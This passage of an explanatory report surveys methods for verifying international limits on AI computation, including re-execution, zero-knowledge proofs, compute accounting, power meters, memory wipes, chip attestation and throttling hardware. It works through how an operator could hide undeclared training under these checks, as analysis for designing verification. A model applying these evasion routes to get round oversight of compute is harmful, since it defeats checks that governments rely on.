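Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure whether they are larger than rounding would cause in an honest computation. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce these choices. It can also process the whole finished answer at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. More than 98% of the tokens then matched exactly. For the rest, the verifier measured how close the operator's token came to being chosen in its own recomputation.

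The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. In one test, the operator secretly ran a version of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. This matters for an agreement because the rounded model uses less chip time, leaving more for undeclared work. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished the rounded model from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that allowed at most 1% false alarms. When the operator also supplied compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. These fingerprints show that the text is consistent with the model, but they don't prove that the model wrote it.

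Detection was worse when the verifier had to allow for different kinds of hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the main version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, or a fault that affected 1% of the tokens, if honest operators might be using either A100 or H200 chips. The main comparison for this model also excluded one honest software package, because its rounding differences were about as large as those of a real violation. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for a treaty, since an honest operator tested 3,200 times a day would set off about 32 alarms daily.

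*TAO* (2025) likewise allows for rounding by calculating the largest possible error at each step and accepting any result within that limit. It added only about 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model. But any tolerance leaves an operator some room to hide information or extra computing.

Cankaya tries to remove the tolerance altogether. In tests on unmodified software, the rounding was almost always predictable from five facts:

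- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the operator has to log one extra number per forward pass. Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPU models. In the most complex part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced 71 million intermediate values exactly.

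The exceptions were some programs that let circuits add their results in the order they finish, which varies unpredictably. Operators can usually avoid these programs. Exact matching also requires accurate records of the software used. Moving to a newer version of Nvidia's software changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an honest operator who forgot to log the update would appear to have lied.

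Exact matching could expose requests that the operator left out of its records, because those requests would change the batch size and therefore the rounding. However, Cankaya found that the batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt reading above about 4,000 tokens. An operator could therefore leave long prompts out of its records without being detected, unless an agreement required software whose rounding always depended on the batch size.

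### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince a verifier that a result is correct without revealing the inputs. The verifier would not need a computer inside the data centre, so Cankaya treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the isolated facility.

Proofs of computation work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The verifier can choose a random column of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 6 × 10^8 operations instead of 2 × 10^12, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator commits to the tables without showing them and proves that they would pass a test of this general kind.

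Creating the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. By the 2-FLOP rule, the pass itself takes about 5.3 × 10^13 FLOP, which an A100 running at half its maximum 16-bit speed would finish in about 0.35 seconds. The proof therefore took more than 2,000 times as long as the inference would. Karvonen and colleagues quote an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, but that assumes a separate proof for every token, when one proof can cover the whole finished text.

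Newer systems are reducing the computation that proofs require. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into a separate one for each layer of the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a specialist at a May meeting of researchers and engineers described two years of progress that made real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

With sampling, even the 2024 speed could be useful. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 GPUs running a model of that size. With 100 of them creating proofs, it could complete about 11,000 a day. A day with no failures would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects the same assurance to take 1,000 GPUs, because the computation needed for a zkLLM proof grew only with the square root of the model's size. That pattern comes from models of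 up to 13 billion parameters. If that computation grew in proportion to size instead, the company would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of its total.

The proofs also work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce a GPU's rounding. Either the verifier would have to accept small differences between the proven result and the one users received, or the proof would have to reproduce the GPU's rounding, which nobody has yet done.

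### Why training is harder to verify

In inference, each answer starts from the same fixed weights, so a verifier can repeat one answer without repeating the others. In training, every step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and small rounding differences build up. The verifier therefore has to start from a saved checkpoint, and each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage by drawing the sample regularly during the run, so the developer can delete the checkpoints it no longer needs.

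Exact repetition is also less developed for training. Cankaya did not test the backward pass, where some common programs add numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives to these programs exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them. *OVIG* (2026), however, describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed. If the verifier has to accept approximate results, a developer can more easily construct a false transcript.

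Capturing the evidence is also harder for training. The taps for inference can surround a group of a few hundred chips, but a large training run connects thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent experiment. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights at every training step and repeats some steps at random. The fingerprint is designed to reveal tampering with even a few weights. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. But the practical version relies on scrambled code that runs on the developer's own machines, and assumes that the developer cannot reverse-engineer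 it. That assumption may be reasonable for checking academic papers, the software's intended use, but it would be a poor one for a government with skilled hackers. The largest model tested also had only 1/250 as many parameters as the one in the earlier example.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are further from practical use than proofs of inference. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second to prove each training step of a model with 10 million parameters, and they consider such methods usually too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding up timings of individual operations on short texts, rather than by proving a complete training run.

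### What else the chips may have run

A true record can still be incomplete. If an operator declares only 60 days of work out of 100, rerunning more of the declared work will not reveal what the chips did on the other 40. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that verified work can prove what an operator did not do only if it adds up to all the computation the chips could have done.

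Network taps limit what the operator could gain from a secret job, because its results would have to leave through a monitored cable or by a hidden route. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden transmissions below about a kilobit per second than to stop them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 127 years. But text is far smaller than model weights, so the operator could leave the secret model where it was and send out its answers. At two bytes per token, the same route could carry more than 5 million tokens a day.

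## How can inspectors rule out undeclared work on chips they already know about?

AI companies already screen their users' requests for banned uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges that it would be fairly easy to add another banned use to this screening, but very hard to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything. Inspectors face the same problem with every kind of declared work. Re-execution can show that declared jobs took place, and network taps can make it hard to get a secret job's results out of the building, but neither shows what else the chips did.

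### What is left after subtraction

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much computation the known chips could have done, subtracts the work it has checked, and investigates the remainder. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Over 180 days, its accounts might look like this:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Most the cluster could have done | 6.2 × 10^26 |
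| Training confirmed by re-execution | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Inference confirmed by re-execution | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Capacity of chips that power meters show were idle | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10^26 |

The method resembles the material balance for uranium. Unlike missing uranium, which must be somewhere, missing computation may never have happened, because chips break down, wait for data or have no jobs to run. The verifier therefore needs evidence about idle time as well as work.

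Baker and colleagues propose getting that evidence from sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, whose readings the operator's software cannot falsify. Re-execution would check each declared job, and the sensors would show the total computation that the jobs should account for.

The chips' speed is the hardest number to establish. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, but in practice it might sustain 4 × 10^14, depending on the software. Suppose the operator's engineers can finish the declared work in 171 days, but the operator says it took 180. Re-execution would confirm every result, yet all 100,000 chips would have been free for nine days. To notice, the verifier would have to know how fast the work could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed and the power the work should draw among the unsolved problems.

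Cankaya suggests that exact re-execution could help, though this is still a proposal. A verifier can often tell from the rounding how many requests a chip was processing together, and could then simulate how busy the hardware should have been and compare that with the number of tokens it produced.

### What a 5% margin allows

In the example, about 5% of the cluster's capacity is unexplained. That is equivalent to 5,000 chips working for the full 180 days:

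5,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 15.6 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is enough computation to train the earlier 500-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens. It is about ten times the estimated computation for DeepSeek-V3, but less than a third of the 10^26 operations above which a US executive order temporarily required developers to report their models.

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any comparison with the current frontier is rough. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers had an average of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025. A developer using 100,000 of them for 100 days could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The hidden run would probably be less than a tenth the size of a current frontier run.

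Whether the margin is acceptable depends on the agreement. At this rate, an operator would need about 19 months to complete a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, but less than six days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. To rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP over 180 days, the verifier would have to account for all but 0.16% of the cluster's capacity.

Margins also add up across clusters. A country with ten such clusters would have 50,000 chips' worth of unexplained capacity, enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days if it could spread one training run across the sites. Negotiators would therefore need to limit unexplained capacity for the whole country as well as for each data centre.

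### What a power meter can rule out

Suppose that a meter records all the energy a chip uses, and that the verifier has confirmed the declared work and its number format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than honest work could have needed. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much secret work an operator could fit under that limit:

hidden operations = (energy saved on declared work + energy saved on overhead) / energy per hidden operation

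On an Nvidia A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending largely on the numbers involved. A verifier monitoring the chip's power use has to allow for 2.19. If an operator's declared work needs only 1.10 picojoules per operation, the remaining 1.09 could power about two undeclared 8-bit operations, which can add as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

Uncertainty about a chip's idle power can also hide undeclared work. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what was loaded and whether it had just finished a heavy job. With meter error included, the uncertainty was 41 watts.

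The hidden work must also fit into the time that remains. An A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity and the hidden work fills the other 58% of the time at double speed:

0.58 × 2 = 1.16

The hidden work could amount to 116% of everything the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic, so the meter would rule out almost no undeclared work. Ordinary AI work is close to this case, since 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is about 40% of an H100's theoretical speed.

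But 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that an operator can optimise every choice at once, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues tried the deception on a real A100, they hid 8-bit work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the honest energy limit.

Further information and assumptions reduce the limit. Each row below includes those from the rows above it. The limits are shares of a chip's theoretical 16-bit capacity, and the last column applies them to 100,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

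| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work, as a share of theoretical capacity | Operations in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| The energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| The energy the declared work uses when repeated at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work needs as much energy per operation as parts of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
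| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^25 |

Even the most favourable case allows about three times as much hidden work as the 5% margin in the example, and it depends on conditions that nobody can yet guarantee. The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for this is ready to use. An antenna beside the rack might detect the clock, but they did not test one. If the clock speed is unknown, repeating the work leaves the limit at about 1. The third row is an assumption about what an operator would want to hide, which no meter can confirm.

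Power meters are more useful for chips that the operator says were idle. With no declared work to mask it, undeclared work could draw only the 41 watts of uncertainty without being detected. That could power language-model computation at about 5% of an A100's theoretical capacity, or the operations that use the least energy at about 26%.

These figures all come from single A100s, measured with each chip's own energy counter. A building's meter would also record cooling and power-supply losses, which would add uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a limit for a whole facility, because an operator could distribute the declared work among chips in whatever way best hides undeclared work.

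### Leaving no memory for a secret job

An undeclared job needs memory as well as time. If a declared model uses 60 GB of a chip's 80 GB, the verifier can fill the other 20 GB with random data and use a timed memory test like the one Monfared and colleagues tried on a single chip. They describe their measurements as indicators of use rather than proofs.

If the operator has moved the data to another server, the extra delay can be very small. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own main memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds and fetch data from another server in one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can detect the difference.

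Filling the spare memory also takes up space that AI services use to keep track of users' conversations. The test would not detect an operator who used the declared model for a banned purpose, since that needs no second model.

The verifier can instead have the operator wipe everything at regular intervals. Afterwards, the chips contain only what has entered through the monitored cables. A secret training run would lose its progress unless the operator had smuggled out the weights, which network taps are meant to prevent. If the 5,000 chips' worth of hidden capacity were wiped every week, a secret run could reach only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP before starting again. Without wipes, it could reach 25 times as much over 180 days.

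In May 2026, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed using memory challenges or proofs of erasure as a foundation for proving what a data centre is doing. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this might avoid replacing or modifying the data centre's hardware. The workshop report describes the idea in a single sentence and gives no prototype results.

### Prototypes of a memory wipe

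The engineering company Amodo Design has built a small version of a memory wipe. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains how it works:

1. The verifier sends the computer a random starting number.
2. The computer calculates a long series of labels from it and writes them over its memory. Each label is a hash of earlier ones.
3. The verifier asks for labels at random positions and sets a time limit for each reply.
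4. The computer can answer in time only if it has stored the labels, because recalculating one would take too long.

The processor in Amodo's tests could calculate about 41,000 hashes within the time limit of one millisecond. The engineers arranged the series so that recalculating any label the verifier might request would take at least 65,536 hashes. Many intermediate labels would be too easy to recalculate, so the computer discards them. In an early design, filling 130 gibibytes (GiB) of memory would have taken 61 hours and required about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold. Dividing the memory into smaller parts made filling it much faster.

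The prototype erased more than 1.9 GB of the 2 GB of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, along with an attached drive. Amodo also measured hashing speeds on Nvidia H200 hardware and used them to estimate that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding its drives. Writing to a 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, so writing to the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

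A weekly wipe would therefore take about 0.4% of the system's time if it skipped the drives and 14% if it included them. Skipping the drives would let a secret training run save its progress on them. Amodo is considering wiping drives in parallel or data-centre designs that keep storage separate from the computing trays.

The wipe also has to cover every connected device at the same time, or the operator could move data to a neighbouring machine and bring it back. The one-millisecond limit would not stop this, since another server can respond in microseconds. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) notes that all software-based methods up to 2019 assumed the device was isolated during the test. AI chips work in large, closely connected groups, so the operator would have to disconnect them or wipe the whole group together, including the network switches, which also have memory.

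Some memory must remain for the software that performs the wipe. Amodo aims to keep it below 1 GiB. If 100,000 chips were in 25,000 trays, 1 GiB in each tray would add up to about 27 terabytes, more than 50 times the space needed for the 500-billion-parameter model's weights. The verifier would also have to check what was in that remaining memory.

*A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) describes a theoretical alternative that would make the verifier's work easier. The computer fills its memory and adds a short cryptographic proof that it calculated the contents correctly, so the verifier can check random positions without recalculating the data.

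### Scientific codes and confidential customers

Many AI data centres also run non-AI work. A cloud company may have customers who design aircraft, price insurance or simulate molecules, and it may have promised not to look at their programs. If 20,000 of the 100,000 chips were assigned to such work and the verifier could not check it, those chips alone could do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of undeclared work in 180 days, four times the 5% margin.

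Scientific computing is harder to account for than AI. A verifier can estimate how much computation a language model uses from the number of parameters it has and tokens it processes, but no similar rule covers every scientific program. Many simulations also leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused because memory speed limits them. Kimpson and colleagues measured matrix multiplication, but they expect energy per operation to depend much more on where the data is stored when memory limits the work.

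The verifier could treat these jobs like AI jobs and repeat random samples. If a climate simulation runs on 10,000 chips and the operator regularly saves its state, repeating 300 one-minute segments would take five hours on a cluster of the same size. This would be hard to do on a small trusted cluster because the simulation may fill the memory of all 10,000 chips, or 800 TB at 80 GB each. One answer from a language model is much easier to repeat because it needs only a few chips.

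Repeating the job would not be enough, either, because a program called "climate" that actually trained a model would give the same result both times. A person or an automated tool would have to examine the code. The trusted data centre that Scher and Thiergart propose could do this confidentially. That might satisfy a company with trade secrets, but cloud customers would have to agree to it in their contracts. Governments would almost certainly refuse to allow it for classified simulations.

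A second option is to leave the jobs unchecked but limit the size of each one. If no unchecked job could use more than 100 chips, each could perform at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 180 days. Customers would keep their privacy, and the verifier would only have to count chips. However, an operator could invent 50 customers and connect their jobs, which would give it 5,000 chips for a secret run. The agreement would therefore also need a cap on all unchecked work combined, and preferably strict limits on the traffic between jobs. Setting the cap high enough to include large scientific projects would add to the unexplained margin.

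The operator could also move non-AI work to other machines, ideally ones that are slow at AI. Every job left in the main data centre would then have to be a declared AI job, which would make the computing there easier to account for. But the operator would have to buy and power a second set of computers, and some simulations would run much more slowly without accelerators. Projects that combine simulation with AI would be hard to split. The separate machines would need their own cap, since a large enough cluster of ordinary processors can also train a model.

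These options are mostly proposals. Cankaya tested exact repetition on language models, but nobody appears to have shown that it works for a varied mix of scientific programs. Capping and moving the work need less new technology, and the weapons laboratories already keep classified and unclassified work on separate machines. But they do this to protect secrets, so their experience does not show whether an outside inspector could detect a training run among the jobs that were moved.

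## Can chips be built to report or restrict their own use?

A chip handles every number in a computation, so its own records could be far more exact than readings from a power meter beside it. Baker and colleagues expect security features inside chips to eventually give the smallest margins of error. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such features could also fill a gap in export controls, which assume officials can verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale but give them no way to do so. Manufacturers already sell some of the technology, mainly to customers who want to protect their data and models from theft.

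### How a chip reports its software

Details differ between manufacturers, but the process usually has five steps:

1. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, it runs a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that software checks the piece after it. A wrong signature halts the process, which engineers call secure boot.
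3. The chip calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it, and adds the hash to a record. Engineers call this measurement, although it measures only files.
4. A feature called confidential computing isolates and encrypts the work in progress, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read or change it.
5. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs the number and its record with the private key. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the record with the hashes of approved software. The signed report is an attestation.

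Later software can add entries to the record but cannot remove them, because each new version depends on the previous one:

new record = hash(old record + hash of the next program)

A malicious program therefore cannot erase its own hash, which the chip recorded before the program started. The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old report, as in a location check.

A valid attestation shows that a chip with a certified key loaded particular software with particular security settings. If the attestation includes a hash of a model's weights, it also shows which model the chip loaded. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model a company is running. An auditor could then tell whether the public was using the same model the auditor had tested.

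### What the software was used for

Suppose an attestation lists an operating system, a driver and PyTorch, a popular library for AI software. Developers use PyTorch both to train models and to run them, so its hash is the same in either case. Even a complete list of software and weights does not show the user's purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws. The chip cannot determine whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

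The verifier could approve only software with a narrow function, such as a program that runs one model and contains no code for updating weights. An attestation would then reveal a lot about how the chip is being used. This would suit a company that runs a single chatbot, but not a cloud company whose customers write their own programs.

Another approach is to attest a monitoring program and have it report on everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters inside the chip that would count clock cycles or other signs of activity. A secure part of the chip would sign the totals so a verifier could confirm which chip they came from.

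The telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built would need similar protection. They list three requirements:

- The monitor must get its readings from a source that the operator's software cannot alter.
- The chip must sign the readings, with safeguards against replaying old ones.
- Secure boot must protect the monitor itself, or the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

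These measures would protect the readings but would not correct the classifier's mistakes. An operator could also submit perfect reports from 20,000 of its 29,000 chips and omit the other 9,000. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which chips make up a cluster as well as what each one reports.

### Trusting the maker, the keys and the site

An attestation is only as reliable as the people who made and handled the chip.

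| Who must be trustworthy | What they could do otherwise |
|---|---|
| The chip's designer | Include a hidden function that signs false records |
| The factory | Alter the circuits or copy the private keys |
| Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing keys | Certify a fake chip, or approve malicious software |
| Whoever controls the site | Tamper with the hardware |

Researchers with physical access to chips have defeated commercial versions of these protections. This weakness matters more under a treaty than in ordinary business. A cloud customer mostly wants protection from hackers and dishonest staff, but a treaty's verifier has to consider that the operator may be the attacker. The operator owns the building and could spend months working on a chip in private.

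Model size is another problem. As of May 2026, confidential computing was typically unsuitable for practical large-scale work with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Even the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need at least seven chips with 80 GB of memory each, so the protection would also have to cover the links between chips.

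Rival governments have particular reasons to distrust attestations from each other's chips. If an American laboratory used American chips to show that it had complied with a treaty, China would be relying on an American company's certificate. The US government might compel the company to hand over its signing keys, and the laboratory could then produce valid attestations for software it never ran. The United States would have the same doubts about chips from Huawei. Governments also worry that foreign chips could be used against them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied installing any.

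*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a rival's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. Baker and colleagues want chip companies to adopt open-source security circuits that anyone can examine. They also want a way to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the published design. They still list both tasks as research problems.

### A guarded processor beside the chip

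*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a separate device, a flexHEG, that rival states could design and inspect together. The device's small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can examine all data and instructions that pass through. Its tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the private keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

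The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their results and release only a short conclusion. In the earlier training example, each of the 29,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The processors could add these figures, compare the total with a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP, and sign a statement that the total was above or below it. The verifier would not learn the exact total, the model's design or the data.

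A flexHEG could also enforce rules, for instance by halting a training run that lacked a required safety test. The chip's owner might set the rules, or a group of states might have to approve them. The guarantee processor could require a software update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

Both sides would still have to check that factories had built the devices correctly. The proposal suggests taking some apart. Suppose a government had secretly altered 29,000 devices out of 10 million. Inspectors would have to dismantle about 1,030, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including an altered one:

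1 − (1 − 0.0029)^1,030 ≈ 0.95

If each device contained a chip worth $30,000, the inspection would destroy about $31 million of hardware. That is affordable for a treaty, but the inspection works only if the inspectors recognise the alteration.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the mechanism into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, or changing only their firmware (the basic software built into a device). An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a purpose-built enclosure.

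The 2025 proposal gave a timeline of several years for strong physical security and sophisticated verification. By May 2026, organisations including Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were recruiting engineers to prototype verification systems, and Anthropic had committed to prototyping a system that would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to particular weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* still describes many approaches as not ready for use at scale. Parts of a flexHEG exist, but a complete device that could withstand a hostile government remains a proposal.

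### Licences that run out

O'Gara and colleagues also describe offline licensing. A regulator would issue each chip a cryptographic licence for a fixed amount of computation, and the chip would stop when it had used that amount. The chip would not need a constant internet connection.

A licence limits how much a chip can compute without showing what the computation was for. The length of the licence also matters a great deal. If each of the 29,000 chips had a licence for one day's work, the cluster could still perform 10^24 FLOP after the regulator stopped issuing new ones:

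29,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

That is the largest training run MIRI's draft treaty would allow. With 30-day licences, the operator could perform 30 times as much computation. Shorter licences would give tighter control, but an interruption at the regulator's office would stop honest operators sooner.

### Limiting the links between chips

Hardware could make large training runs difficult without affecting smaller jobs. Training a large model requires far more traffic between machines than running one, so several proposals would restrict connections between machines. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. A manufacturer could build a fixed group of chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything else. Or each chip could check the identities of the chips it connects to and enforce a limit that a regulator could change.

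Fixed groups would be awkward to repair. If 5% of chips failed each year, an operator with 29,000 would have to replace about four a day, and the hardware would need a secure way to accept the replacements. Adjustable limits avoid some of that difficulty but give attackers another function to target. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator might need to compromise only a few devices to connect groups that are supposed to be separate.

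The limit might also become ineffective without any tampering. Ordinary training exchanges results about every second, so it would be far too slow over a link that takes seven minutes to carry 500 gigabytes. If developers could exchange results once a day, the transfer would take up only 0.5% of the time. It is uncertain whether a large model would learn well with such infrequent exchanges, but researchers are improving methods of training over slow connections.

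To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made and sold the A800 and H800 for China. They were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had less bandwidth for moving data in and out (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s, so this moderate reduction did not prevent an able developer from training a large model, although a much stricter limit might.

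### Slowing selected work

Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining their classifier with hardware that automatically slows forbidden work. They cite *Differential Architecture*, a paper on limiting the performance of chosen applications, as forthcoming at ISCA, a computer architecture conference. The advance programme of ISCA (2026) lists no paper under that title. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) present a detailed design of the same general kind in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*.

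Their design restricts a chip's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps frequently used data close to the arithmetic circuits. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, different restrictions affected different phases of inference:

| Restriction | Loss of speed when reading a prompt | Loss of speed when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the cache to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Make the cache respond eight times more slowly | 3% | 80% |

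Prompt reading reuses the same data many times, so it needs a large cache, while text generation depends more on fast responses. The added circuits are tiny, with each restriction needing at most roughly 10,000 one-bit storage elements. The slowest restriction takes effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

The simulations covered language-model inference, not training. Since the forward pass of training resembles prompt reading, a smaller cache would probably slow training as well. An 80% reduction in training speed would stretch the 100-day run in the earlier example to 500 days, unless the operator used five times as many chips. But the smaller cache would also slow prompt reading for ordinary users, and perhaps scientific programs that depend on the cache. Ma and colleagues designed the mechanism to restrain a dangerous AI model during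 an emergency, and they leave the decision to activate it to another system. Under a treaty, that decision would require the same uncertain classification of workloads as any other method.

### Chips built only for inference

Some companies already design chips mainly for running models. ISCA's programme includes Raptor, which the company d-Matrix built for "generative inference". If operators used such chips to serve the public, inspectors could concentrate on the remaining general-purpose chips.

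Restricting a chip to inference is difficult because a backward pass consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as a forward pass. A chip with too little memory or precision for efficient training might still be able to train slowly. A stricter design could store one model's weights permanently in the circuits so that nobody could update them, but the owner would need new hardware for every new model. Inference chips could also supply data to a separate training site, as in the earlier two-site example.

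Commercial designs may not stay specialised, either. The same programme describes MTIA-3 as Meta's first training chip, which implies that Meta built its earlier MTIA chips for other work. A treaty with lighter rules for inference chips would need to require tests of what each new generation can do, instead of relying on the product's name.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that the GeForce RTX 3060, its new graphics card for gamers, would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half the normal speed. Miners had been buying up graphics cards, and Nvidia wanted to keep some for gamers while selling miners a separate product. The card detected the mining calculation and slowed it without affecting games. Nvidia added the limiter to more cards that May. Within about a year, miners had restored full speed.

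Limiting Ethereum mining was an easier problem than restricting AI training, because mining used one well-known calculation, while developers can train models in many ways. The people trying to bypass the limiter were also private customers seeking profit, with far fewer resources than a government. On the other hand, Nvidia sold the cards to people who could experiment with them at home, and nobody inspected the cards afterwards, whereas a treaty could require sealed enclosures and regular visits. The episode is therefore strong evidence against relying on a limiter alone, but weaker evidence against using one in a guarded data centre.

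### Replacing the chips already in use

New security features do not help with old chips. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

Old chips would still matter under a treaty limit on training, even as their share of total capacity shrank, because the limit is an absolute number of FLOP. If total capacity doubled every nine months, as the industry's quarterly additions have been doing, and every new chip had secure features from now on, today's chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total after three years. But the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could carry out about 550 of the 29,000-chip training runs at once. Governments would have to monitor these chips by other means, buy them back or wait for them to wear out.

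The three years would begin only after engineers had finished the design and manufacturers had adopted it. During that time, honest operators would also face higher costs and a risk of accidental shutdowns. If a tamper sensor mistakenly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, an operator with 29,000 chips would lose 29 a year, worth about $870,000 at $30,000 each.

### When reporting becomes an off-switch

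A chip that only signs reports gives its maker no direct way to stop it. If the chip needs a licence or regular updates to keep working, whoever provides them can shut it down by withholding them. If chips needed an update every three months, a government that controlled the updates could disable a rival's chips within three months during a trade dispute. Buyers who ran hospitals or banks on those chips would have good reason to choose another supplier.

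*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that devices configured only for verification would give governments no coercive power they lacked before. Whether this is true depends on who controls the software. If the manufacturer can update a reporting program remotely, it may be able to add a command that stops the chip. As one safeguard against this kind of abuse, the proposal separates the circuit that responds to tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

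Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If five states all had to approve each update, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If three approvals were enough, no single state could stop them, but three could still act against the other two. Negotiators could let chips continue under the old rules when an update was late, but then an operator could block an update to avoid a security fix.

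## Why did verification of the Biological Weapons Convention fail, and is the case comparable?

Better monitoring hardware is of little use if governments refuse to let anyone install it. Like AI chips, biotechnology equipment can be used for both lawful and forbidden work, and governments discussed how to inspect it for ten years without agreeing.

### A ban on purposes

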